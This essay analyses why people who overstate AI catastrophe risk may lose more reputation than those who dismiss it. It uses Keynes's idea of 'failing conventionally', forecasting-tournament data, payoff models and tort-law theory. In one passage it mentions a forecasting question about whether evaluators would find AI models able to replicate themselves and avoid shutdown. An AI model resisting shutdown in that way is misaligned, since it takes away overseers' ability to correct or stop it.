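# Asymmetric accountability for alarmist and dismissive estimates of AI risk

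## What does it mean to fail conventionally about AI risk?

Researchers, executives and professional forecasters often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity, or in some cases human extinction. Insiders call this number p(doom), which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes as shorthand for a best guess. These estimates vary widely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, had 22 forecasters and specialists debate the question for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that, by the end, the median member of the "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

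Suppose one forecaster publishes a 20% estimate of AI risk and another publishes 0.1%. Either may lose reputation, funding or a job over the estimate, but whoever penalizes them will have to judge it by something other than the outcome. Accountability is asymmetric if overstating a danger and understating it have unequal personal consequences.

An *alarmist estimate* is a stated probability of AI catastrophe high enough to call for costly precautions. A *dismissive estimate* is one low enough to imply that special precautions are unnecessary. Neither word implies that the estimate is wrong. A *false alarm* is a warning about a danger that was not real, and a *missed danger* is a real danger that somebody dismissed.

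A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% is dismissive only if he treats that figure, or lets others treat it, as a reason to do nothing special. With eight billion people alive, a 0.1% risk means eight million expected deaths, which is not obviously a reason to relax. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 exercise thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk.

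### Why nobody scores an extinction forecast

Scoring a weather forecaster is easy because rain is common. We can take a hundred days on which she gave a 20% chance of rain and check whether it rained on about twenty of them. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Human extinction can happen at most once, so forecasts of it can't be scored over many cases. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects to quantifying the risk at all because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a track record of predicting one.

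If humanity is alive at the deadline, the forecaster who said 20% gets a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 for this single forecast, and the one who said 0.1% gets 0.001² = 0.000001. If humanity is extinct, the penalties are 0.8² = 0.64 and 0.999², or almost 1. The higher estimate scores better in that case, but nobody is left to calculate the scores. The lower estimate therefore gets the better score in every future where someone is alive to calculate it, even if the true risk was 20% or 50%.

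Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in 2040, because the question stays open until the deadline. The definition of catastrophe can delay scoring further. The 2023 exercise counted both extinction and unrecoverable collapse, such as a human population that stays below one million for at least a million years.

A worse score on one case does not refute a forecast, because a probability strictly between 0 and 1 allows for both outcomes. Someone who puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 20% thinks survival is four times as likely, so if humanity survives, she has seen what she thought would probably happen. An onlooker should learn only a little from it. If she gave survival a probability of 0.8 and another forecaster gave it 0.999, the ratio is about 1.25, which moves a person who began with even odds between the two forecasters to about 56 to 44 in his favour. Extinction would shift the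 same person's odds by a factor of 200 in her favour, but nobody would be left to observe it.

Extreme estimates are easier to discredit than moderate ones. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, according to Scribner. If such an estimate came with a deadline, humanity's survival past that date would almost completely discredit it, but an estimate with no deadline can't be tested this way.

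A forecaster's record on nearer questions is one possible substitute for the missing score. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction), and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The results on four AI benchmarks give the worried side some support, since superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI systems made, while domain experts had given 24.6%. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions.

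Near-term questions about AI danger itself do not help much more. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both camps to find questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

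### Keynes's investor and Keynes's banker

When there is no outcome to check an estimate against, an audience can still compare it with everyone else's. Ninety years ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes described how this comparison affects people's incentives, and the phrase "fail conventionally" is his.

The phrase "fail conventionally" comes from chapter 12 of Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), which deals with how investors form expectations about the distant future. Keynes thought they mostly can't, because the basis for estimating what a railway or a copper mine will yield in ten years "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing". Investors therefore rely on the convention of assuming that the present state of affairs will continue unless they have a specific reason to expect a change. The professionals, who might do better, use most of their skill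 to guess what the market will think in three months or a year.

Keynes wrote that wherever committees, boards or banks manage the money, the investor who looks far ahead gets the most criticism, because he seems eccentric and rash to average opinion. If he succeeds, that only confirms the belief that he is rash. If he fails in the short run, which Keynes thought very likely, he gets little mercy. This is the reasoning behind Keynes's maxim that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally." The committee judges the investor by how odd his method looks, so even a good result does not count in his favor.

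Keynes had said something similar about bankers in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values*, written in August 1931 during the banking crisis. Banks lent only part of an asset's value, and by convention a safety margin of 20 to 30% was considered adequate. Prices then fell by more than this margin could absorb. The main traded commodities lost about 25% on average over eighteen months, with many important ones down 40 to 50% or more, and in most countries leading shares fell by 40 to 50%. Keynes believed that a really conservative valuation would show a significant proportion of the world's banks to be insolvent. He wrote that a "sound" banker is one who is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that nobody can really blame him, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it.

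To fail conventionally is to be wrong in the same way as one's respected peers, so that the error does little harm to one's reputation. The banker's case shows why this protects him: a critic would want to point to a comparable person who did better, and there isn't one. (Economists have since studied a related behaviour, reputational herding, in which people follow the prevailing view against their own evidence.)

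Much of this applies to estimates of AI risk. Little is known, and the audience has to judge the speaker long before the outcome. The convention also has a counterpart, since Rosenberg and colleagues found the sceptics somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Treating the sceptics' starting point as mere timidity would be unfair, because individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple algorithm that predicted no change. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

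In Keynes's examples, people are still around afterwards to judge who was right. An investor dismissed by his committee can point to what the shares did later, or hold them himself and get rich. The ruined banker of 1931 has to face depositors, successors and historians, even if they are inclined to be kind. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to reward the alarmists or hold the dismissers to account. Keynes's investor could also look up the conventional valuation in the newspaper, while it's much less clear what the conventional estimate of AI risk is.

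### The estimates now in circulation

The dispute reached the general news in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger wrote on X that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans was ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. This was his personal view, not Anthropic's, according to the Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, and he later said that the risk from today's models remains low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had given a figure of 10 to 20% on CNN in August and said that anybody who offers such figures is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. On 9 September he told the television programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect.

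People who work on these risks professionally give higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median of 25% among 59 attendees at a February 2026 summit on existential security, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. The question covered permanent human disempowerment as well as extinction, and ran to 2100, so the 25% is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure. The sample is also self-selected, since most of these people decided long ago that the danger deserves their careers.

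Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is on the other side. Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Marcus (2026) told readers on 10 September, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, not to worry about extinction by 2030. Marcus dismisses only that scenario. He thinks AI is already doing harm and that many of its other risks are real.

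LeCun gives no number. The closest he comes, in Scribner's account, is saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Precise low estimates come from forecasting exercises such as the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). The lack of a number matters for accountability because nobody can score "not worried", even in principle. Hubinger published a figure and a date, so his critics can at least quote them back to him in 2036.

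A survey from December 2024 shows how hard it would be to choose a safe middle estimate. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that respondents' probabilities for extinction or extreme disempowerment were 1% at the 25th percentile, 10% at the median and 25% at the 75th percentile. Someone who says 1% and someone who says 25% can each point to about a quarter of the respondents who hold a more extreme view in the same direction.

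### Four claims in the argument

Writers disagree about whether alarmist or dismissive forecasters run the greater personal risk. *When the Alarm Bell Is Silenced*, an opinion essay about the AI safety field, flatly asserts that saying what one really believes about extinction would end an academic career. Marcus has the opposite impression. He writes that the people he calls Doomers are "fabulous at getting publicity" and have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars.

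The argument that alarm costs a speaker more than dismissal rests on four claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. Extinction leaves nobody to assign blame, so a dismisser never answers for the worst mistake he could make. This covers only total catastrophes. A disaster that killed ten million people would leave plenty of survivors to ask who had called it impossible.

2. Prevention earns no credit. When precautions work, the result is an *averted disaster*, a real danger that precautions stopped, and an onlooker may be unable to tell it from a false alarm. Whether onlookers are really so blind is open to doubt. The optimists whose case the Los Angeles Times set out in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) do acknowledge that people fixed the Y2K computer bug. They then take this as grounds for calm about AI.

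3. Warners take the blame for what precautions cost. A postponed product or a lost year of revenue is visible, and the people who bear the loss know who they are. For the claim to hold, somebody must first have adopted the precautions, and the losers must then blame the person who gave the warning more than the official or executive who acted on it.

4. Dismissal imposes only *diffuse costs*, meaning costs spread over so many people that no one of them has much reason to hold their author to account. An extra one-in-a-thousand chance of death for everyone alive is an enormous loss in total and a small one to each person. A company that has lost a year's sales will hire lawyers and lobbyists; the eight billion are unlikely to organise against a commentator who told them not to worry. The way to check is to find people who dismissed a danger that turned out to be real, and to see what happened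 to them.

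## What does each speaker gain or lose in each outcome?

Suppose two speakers have the same evidence about AI, and one publishes an alarmist estimate while the other publishes a dismissive one. The danger may turn out to be real, in which case it ends in extinction, in a visible disaster that leaves survivors, or in an averted disaster. Or there may never have been any danger. If all four claims in the argument are right, the speakers' reputations change as follows:

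| Outcome | What observers see | Speaker who warned | Speaker who dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody is left to observe | 0 | 0 |
| Visible disaster with survivors | A disaster | +G | −D |
| Averted disaster | **No disaster** | −L | 0 |
| No danger | **No disaster** | −L | 0 |

The bold entries mark the two outcomes that observers can't tell apart. L is what the warner loses after an apparent false alarm, G is what she gains when a disaster visibly proves her right, and D is what the dismisser loses when the same disaster proves him wrong. The warner may also get a reward, A, such as attention or donations. The table omits A because she gets it before anyone knows the outcome and keeps it in all four cases.

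Both entries for extinction are zero because nobody survives to praise or blame anyone. The table covers only reputation, so it leaves out the harm to the speakers of dying. Its entries also rest on the assumption that what one person says does not change the outcome.

A visible disaster is the only outcome in which the public can see that a danger was real. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) recount that economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis later gained a lot of attention and a reputation for superior foresight. They also describe the serious consequences that people who gave no warning can face. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, though Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists.

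After an averted disaster, the warner loses L although she was right, and the dismisser pays nothing although he was wrong.

If there was no danger, the warner loses L for the false alarm and the dismisser neither gains nor loses anything. If the dismisser would instead gain something for staying calm, we can add that gain to L, because the choice between warning and dismissing depends only on the difference between the two entries in each row.

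### When does warning pay?

Nobody has measured L, G, D and A for AI risk, so the calculation below only illustrates how they interact.

Let *p* be the speaker's private probability that the danger is real, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe unless precautions stop it. If the danger is real, she assigns probability *e* to extinction, *s* to a survivable disaster, and *a* to an averted disaster, where *e* + *s* + *a* = 1.

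If she warns, she collects A for certain. She gains G with probability ps, and she loses L if there was no danger (probability 1 − p) or if precautions averted the disaster (probability pa). Her expected payoff is

A + psG − L(1 − p + pa).

If she dismisses the danger, she loses D with probability ps and nothing otherwise, so her expected payoff is −psD. Since e + s + a = 1, the probability of an apparent false alarm, 1 − p + pa, equals 1 − p(e + s). Warning therefore pays better than dismissing when

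p > (L − A) / [s(G + D) + L(e + s)].

The right-hand side is the *warning threshold*. A speaker who cares only about reputation would gain by warning if their private probability is above it. The table below gives the threshold for a baseline where the three reputational stakes are equal, and for three changes to that baseline.

| Case | Calculation | Warning threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: L = G = D = 1, A = 0, e = 0.25, s = 0.5, a = 0.25 | 1 / 1.75 | 57% |
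| Diffuse blame: baseline with D = 0.2 | 1 / 1.35 | 74% |
| Mostly extinction: baseline with e = 0.6, s = 0.1, a = 0.3 | 1 / 0.9 | 111%, so warning never pays |
| Rewarded alarm: baseline with A = 0.5 | 0.5 / 1.75 | 29% |

Even with equal stakes, a speaker benefits from warning only if they think the danger is more likely than not. If the dismisser's blame is reduced to a fifth, the threshold rises to a probability of almost three in four.

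A threshold of 111% means that someone who holds the "mostly extinction" shares does better by dismissing the danger even if she is certain it is real. If she warns, she has a 10% chance of gaining 1 and a 30% chance of losing 1, for an expected loss of 0.2. If she dismisses, she has a 10% chance of losing 1, for an expected loss of 0.1. In general, warning is never the better choice when aL is greater than s(G + D) + A.

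If the immediate reward, A, is greater than L, the threshold is negative, so a speaker gains by warning even if they believe there is no danger at all.

Averted disasters do more than extinction to keep the warner's threshold high. If she shifts ten percentage points from visible disaster to extinction, her threshold rises from the baseline of 57% to about 65%. If she shifts them to averted disaster instead, it rises to 69%. The warner loses her vindication in both outcomes, but only an averted disaster also brings the penalty for a false alarm. So the claim that prevention earns no credit matters more to the argument than its less dramatic subject suggests.

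### Comparing published estimates with the threshold

A published p(doom) is usually lower than p because it leaves out the dangers that the speaker expects precautions to stop. If a quarter of real dangers end in extinction, as in the baseline, someone who gives extinction a 10% chance has a p of 40%. The baseline threshold of 57% corresponds to an extinction estimate of about 14%.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). If we count disempowerment with extinction, the median answer gives a p of 20% under the baseline shares. A researcher who gave the median answer expects an 85% chance of an apparent false alarm and a 10% chance of vindication,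 so the expected payoff is −0.75 for warning and −0.10 for dismissing.

It is harder to tell which side of the threshold the well-known warners are on. Hubinger puts extinction at over 10%, which implies a p above 40%, but he gave no upper limit, so he could be on either side. Hinton's range of 10 to 20% implies a p between 40 and 80%, which straddles the threshold. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. If Amodei's phrase covers visible disasters as well as extinction, his p is about 33%, so at the baseline he would lose by warning.

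Amodei's warnings don't prove that he is sincere, even if he would seem to lose more than he gains by making them. An immediate reward of about 0.42 would lower the threshold to 33%, and outsiders can't easily tell how large such rewards are. According to Axios, people widely took Hubinger's post for either a communications gaffe or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. In effect, they disagreed about whether the immediate reward, A, was small or large.

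Speakers with very high estimates can't accept the baseline shares, because under those shares the chance of extinction never exceeds 25%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which compiles its figures from other lists, puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, above 95%. It notes that people mean different things by "doom". If Yudkowsky means extinction, he must think that the danger is almost certainly real and that it will almost certainly kill everyone. That leaves at most 5% for everything else. If the whole 5% goes to visible disaster, warning raises his expected payoff by 0.10 compared with dismissing. If it goes to averted disaster, warning lowers it by 0.05. Either way, future vindication gives him almost no reason to speak, so he must have another, which could be conviction that he is right or an audience that pays well.

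The threshold is equally uninformative about the motives of dismissers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that LeCun believes the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is effectively zero. Somebody who believes that will dismiss the danger whether or not his reputation benefits. If reputation were all that mattered, an audience could conclude from a dismissal at the baseline only that the speaker's p was below 57%.

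### When should society act?

Society faces a simpler calculation when deciding whether to take a precaution. The precaution costs the same whether or not the danger is real, and without it the catastrophe happens with probability p. If the precaution always works, it is worth taking when p exceeds its cost divided by the loss it prevents. With a cost of 1 and a loss of 100, society should act when p is above 1%. If the precaution prevents only half of catastrophes, the threshold rises to 2%.

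If a speaker's p is between 1% and 57%, society would be better off acting on the speaker's private belief, but the speaker would gain by playing it down. The median AI researcher's p of 20% is within this range.

The two thresholds are so far apart because they have no terms in common. The speaker's formula includes neither the cost of the precaution nor the number of people who would die. Her threshold would be the same for a disaster that killed a thousand people as for one that killed a billion, unless the larger death toll increased G or D.

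The loss of 100 is arbitrary, and for extinction it may be far too small. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a benevolent planner who weighs faster economic growth from AI against the chance that AI kills everyone. In their model, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk, and might prefer not to build the technology if the risk can't be brought to zero. If wellbeing can keep rising without limit as people get richer, the planner may accept the gamble, but would still pay a lot to lower the risk.

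### A formal model of cautious experts

Economists have studied a similar problem in organisations. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, try to explain why senior experts seem to recommend risky options less often than junior ones. Their model has one expert and one principal, meaning the person or body that acts on the advice. It runs as follows:

1. The expert privately observes a signal about whether a risky option would succeed, and forms a probability of success.
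2. She recommends either the risky option or a safe one.
3. The principal always carries out safe advice. It carries out risky advice only some of the time, and more often if the expert has a high reputation.
4. If the principal tries the risky option, everyone sees whether it worked. Success raises the expert's reputation and failure lowers it. She may also get a bonus for success.
5. If the principal does the safe thing, nobody learns anything about the expert and her reputation stays the same.

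The expert recommends the risky option when her probability of success is above a cutoff:

cutoff = loss from failure / (gain from success + bonus + loss from failure).

If the gain and the loss are both 1 and there is no bonus, the cutoff is 50%. If the gain falls to 0.1, the cutoff is 91%, and if it falls to 0.01, the cutoff is 99%. The cutoff approaches 100% as the gain approaches 0, because an expert who gains nothing from being right will take the chance only if she is certain to succeed.

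Applying this to AI means treating a warning as the "risky recommendation". This mapping is not theirs, and it can be confusing, because their examples of risky advice include innovative medical procedures and bold product launches, while a warning about AI is usually advice to slow down. But both expose the adviser to a visible failure, while conventional advice leaves her position unchanged.

If every real danger ends in a visible disaster (s = 1) and there is no immediate reward, the warning threshold reduces to their formula, L / (G + D + L), with D in place of the bonus. Blaming dismissers who turn out to be wrong therefore has the same effect on the choice as giving a bonus to warners who turn out to be right.

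Lukyanov and Vlasova's cutoff can never exceed 100%. In their model, a good project that the principal tries always looks like a success, so an expert who is certain of success has nothing to fear. A correct warning, by contrast, can look like a failure if somebody acts on it, which is how the warning threshold reaches 111%.

Their model assumes that rejected advice leaves no record of success or failure, so the probability that the principal follows the advice cancels out of the cutoff. This assumption also fits AI badly. Even if everyone ignores a warning about AI, the public will eventually see whether the disaster happens, and the person who gave the warning can still look foolish if it doesn't.

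### Are famous experts more cautious?

Lukyanov and Vlasova find that the cutoff rises with reputation under one condition. As an expert's reputation grows, both the gain from a success and the loss from a failure may change. She becomes more cautious if

cutoff × increase in the gain ≤ (1 − cutoff) × increase in the loss.

Suppose an expert has a cutoff of 60%, and a step up in reputation adds 0.1 to what she gains from a success and 0.2 to what she loses from a failure. At her cutoff, her expected gain rises by 0.06 and her expected loss by 0.08, so she becomes more cautious. If the step adds only 0.1 to the loss, her expected loss rises by 0.04 and she becomes bolder. Lukyanov and Vlasova themselves give a counterexample of this second kind.

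They also try to derive the condition from how a rational audience would update its opinion of an expert, but the derivation has a sign error. It implies that the higher an expert's initial reputation, the lower their reputation after a failure. If two experts fail in the same way, and the failure implies the same thing about their ability, the one who started with the higher reputation should still have the higher reputation afterwards. So it is safer to treat the condition as an assumption. If it holds for AI, a Nobel laureate such as Hinton needs more private conviction to issue a warning than an unknown researcher does.

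A follow-up paper, *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025), better explains why reputation discourages bold advice. People can see who recommended a project that failed, but nobody sees the value lost when an adviser keeps a good project to herself. The audience also can't see how confident an adviser was, so it judges her as a typical person who recommends risky projects. An adviser who only just decided to speak is less confident than that, so she is more likely to fail than the audience assumes and expects to lose reputation on average.

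The effect can be small. In their numerical example, where the adviser has her own stake in the project as well as her reputation, the confidence she needs before recommending it rises only from 50% to about 52.5%. The example illustrates the model and is not evidence about real advisers, but it suggests that the 57% and 74% figures depend heavily on the assumption that speakers care only about reputation. Lukyanov and colleagues also acknowledge that the effect can reverse, because advisers who privately know how good they are may recommend too many risky projects.

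### Silence and hedging

The table has only two speakers, but most people who have a view on AI risk say nothing in public. A silent person scores zero in every outcome. At the baseline, warning scores better than silence only when p is above 80%, because silence also avoids the possible loss of D. Dismissing never scores better than silence in this table, because the dismisser's best entry is zero. Many people dismiss AI risk anyway, so either dismissal carries some reward that the table leaves out or they believe what they say. If there is such a reward, A has to mean the immediate reward for warning minus the immediate reward for dismissing.

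Speakers can also choose a number in between. Someone who says 10% can claim after a disaster that she warned everybody, or after a decade without one that she always thought survival was nine times as likely. If audiences accept both defences, G, D and L all shrink and speakers no longer face a sharp choice between the two columns.

Experiments can partly test whether audiences do accept them. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 258 people to imagine acting on a financial adviser's forecast about a stock. Some participants read that the stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, and others read that it had "about a 20% chance". They then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser.

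The adviser who had given the number kept more credibility than the one who had said "unlikely" when the stock rose, but got less credit when it fell. Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" directs attention to the possibility that it will. In earlier experiments, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018, *When unlikely outcomes occur*) also found that communicators lost the least credibility after an unlikely event when their forecast was numerical, whether a single figure or a range.

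So a numerical estimate does seem to work as a hedge. A person who gives a 20% chance of AI catastrophe gets some protection if it happens and some extra suspicion if it doesn't. But the participants were judging an invented stock tip with an outcome one year away, and nobody in the story had spent money on precautions because of the number. People who had lost a year's revenue to precautions might be less forgiving of a 20% estimate if the catastrophe didn't happen.

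### What if the audience remembers only disasters?

L may also be much smaller than the argument assumes. Lerch and colleagues call it the "forecaster's dilemma" when the public checks forecasts only after an extreme event. Nobody then checks the false alarms, so always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) likewise notes that an exaggerated forecast does the forecaster no harm as long as the extreme event does not occur. In the formula for the warning threshold, this means L = 0, so warning is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a visible disaster is at all possible.

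Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a simulation. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. Another, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's predictions, a large bias when most outcomes lie between −2 and 2. Over all 10,000 cases, the average squared error is 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But for the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist looks better, with an error of 1.61 compared with the good forecaster's 2.12.

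Forecasters who care more about early rewards than late ones also do best by overstating the probability of an event that could happen at any time before a deadline, according to Hoga and Lehmann (2026) in *Time preference effects in forecasting*. A forecaster who says the event will happen can be proved right next month, while one who says it won't must wait for the deadline.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening early and a 10% chance of happening late, and she values an early reward twice as much as a late one. Her true probability is 20%, but under Hoga and Lehmann's two-period formula for the Brier score, her best report is about 27%. They also found strong evidence in forecasting tournament data that forecasters respond to this incentive.

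A distant penalty for a false alarm about AI may therefore have little influence on a speaker today. If she cares half as much about L because it lies decades away, the baseline threshold falls from 57% to 36%. But these incentives apply only to predicting disasters that leave survivors to judge the forecast. A forecaster gets no early reward for predicting extinction correctly, and if extinction is the only possible disaster, people can only ever check the warnings that prove to be false alarms.

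### What if the speaker cares about more than reputation?

Most people are somewhat uncomfortable publicly saying what they don't believe. If avoiding that discomfort is worth 0.5 to a speaker who privately fears AI, it has the same effect as an immediate reward of 0.5 for warning, and her threshold at the baseline is 29%. Lukyanov and Vlasova consider experts who care about results as well as reputation, and they too find that these other motives can offset or reinforce the caution.

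A speaker's concern for survival matters only if she thinks her warning might help, so we have to drop the assumption that one speaker changes nothing. But a successful warning can hurt her reputation. Suppose a very influential speaker's warning would prevent half of the visible disasters in the baseline. In those cases the public would blame her for a false alarm instead of applauding her, and her threshold would rise from 57% to 80%.

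But her interest in staying alive favors warning, and a little influence over the outcome is enough to outweigh the reputational loss. Suppose an ordinary speaker thinks her warning has a one in a thousand chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen, and she considers extinction ten thousand times as bad as the embarrassment of a false alarm. That adds 2.5p to the value of warning and lowers her threshold for warning to about 24%.

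## Why does a total catastrophe leave no one to blame?

Blame after an ordinary disaster depends on four conditions: someone survives and complains, an inquiry finds out what happened, the inquiry traces it to a decision or statement by an identifiable person, and someone has the power to punish that person. The prosecution of the L'Aquila scientists met all four.

If humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to investigate the careless decision that led to it, even if a record of that decision survives on a server. The person who made the decision is also dead and can't be punished.

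Blame prevents harm mostly by deterring people before a disaster. An engineer who expects investigators to read her maintenance log after an accident will check the valve today. The punishment she expects is roughly the chance of an accident, times the chance that somebody holds her to account, times the severity of the penalty. If the accident would cause human extinction, nobody would be left to hold her to account, so the expected punishment is zero however severe the legal penalty. Likewise, a commentator who dismisses AI risk has only a reputation to lose, and can expect to lose none of it if extinction proves the dismissal wrong.

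Extinction would leave no one to credit the person who warned of it or blame the person who dismissed it, so it doesn't by itself make accountability asymmetric. The asymmetry comes from the decades without a catastrophe, when people can blame the warner for a false alarm.

### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

Economists who study accident law have analysed a milder version of this problem. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines accident liability as the law that determines when a victim is entitled to recover losses from the injurer. Recovery requires a victim, or at least an heir, who can make a claim. Liability also works better if the injurer can pay.

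*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines injurers who are "judgment proof", meaning that they owe more in damages than they have. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses everything either way.

Suppose a firm worth $10 million runs a plant with a 1% chance of an accident that would cause $1 billion of harm. A $500,000 safety system would eliminate that risk, preventing $10 million of expected harm, so society should want the firm to buy it. But the firm can't lose more than $10 million, so its own expected loss is only $100,000, and it does better without the system.

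In Shavell's model, injurers with few enough assets take no care at all. They also take up activities they should avoid. His example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which frees an injurer who took proper care from liability. Suppose the firm is worth $80 million and the safety system only halves the chance of an accident, from 1% to 0.5%. If the firm is liable for every accident it causes, the system saves it an expected $400,000, which is less than the price. If buying the system counts as proper care and ends the firm's liability, the system saves it an expected $800,000, so the firm buys it.

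Shavell was writing about accidents, but a speaker can't lose more reputation than he has, just as the firm can't lose more than its assets. A columnist who wrongly dismisses a danger may lose his column and his standing, and he loses about the same whether the disaster kills a million people or a hundred million. So D, the dismisser's loss after a visible disaster, can't keep rising with the number of deaths.

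Speakers may also benefit from something like a negligence rule with a lower standard of care. If the public excuses anyone who relied on respectable experts, someone who dismisses the danger can protect himself by quoting a few, which is much easier than studying the danger. Keynes's banker relied on the same excuse.

Extinction is worse for deterrence than anything in Shavell's model, where the firm with $10 million still has that money to lose. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the judgment-proof injurer from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. Extinction is more like the second problem, but it also eliminates the plaintiff and the court.

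Gabriel Weil applies both ideas to AI in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Nobody can sue after AI has wiped out or enslaved humanity, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company responsible and cause more damage than any plausible insurance policy would cover. Under assumptions he considers plausible, most of the expected harm from AI comes from cases where enforcing a damages award would be impractical.

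### Posner and Wiener on extreme risks

Richard Posner, an American judge who helped found the economic analysis of law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. In its chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he complained that the law was "making little contribution" to controlling such risks. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One* that Posner concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they would need decades more scientific progress to become a real threat.

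Posner's explanation for the neglect of these risks is largely psychological. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Thinking about the indeterminate*, he thought people find it hard to take an event seriously when there is no historical record from which to estimate its frequency. If he is right, people might neglect the risk of extinction even if they could be held accountable for it afterwards.

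Posner's estimate of the cost of extinction shows how little a lawsuit could recover. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, reports that Posner valued each life at only $50,000 to show that precautions were worthwhile even at that low figure. The loss of 12 billion present and future people then comes to $600 trillion, of which a company worth $1 trillion could pay about a sixth of 1%. Parson criticises Posner's cost-benefit framework as thin and unevenly applied, but a more realistic value of life would widen the gap.

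Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, named Posner's subject the "tragedy of the uncommons" in that review. In the tragedy of the commons, each fisherman has an incentive to overfish, but a society that has seen its catch decline can learn to limit fishing. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies can't learn from experience in this way when catastrophes are rare. He considers this a better reason for precaution than uncertainty.

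Wiener lists "underdeterrence" among the causes of neglect, along with two psychological ones: the "unavailability" of events nobody can remember and "mass numbing", the weak emotional response to very large numbers of deaths. He also thinks that experts worry more than the public about rare extreme risks, while the public often worries more than experts about dangers people have experienced. So a speaker who warns about extinction may face an audience less worried than she is.

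Lipsitch (2016) puts more weight on incentives, arguing that it can be rational to treat an unpredictable risk as less probable than it is. Some of the reasons apply to individuals and governments as well as to firms. Incentives and psychology can also work together, since a person may ignore extinction both because they can't imagine it and because they won't be blamed for it.

### Wouldn't the dismisser die too?

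The obvious objection is that anyone who wrongly dismisses the risk of extinction will die too, a worse penalty than any court would impose. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider this objection in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for their 2025 book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask why anyone would build a machine that kills everyone, since "If everyone dies, they die too."

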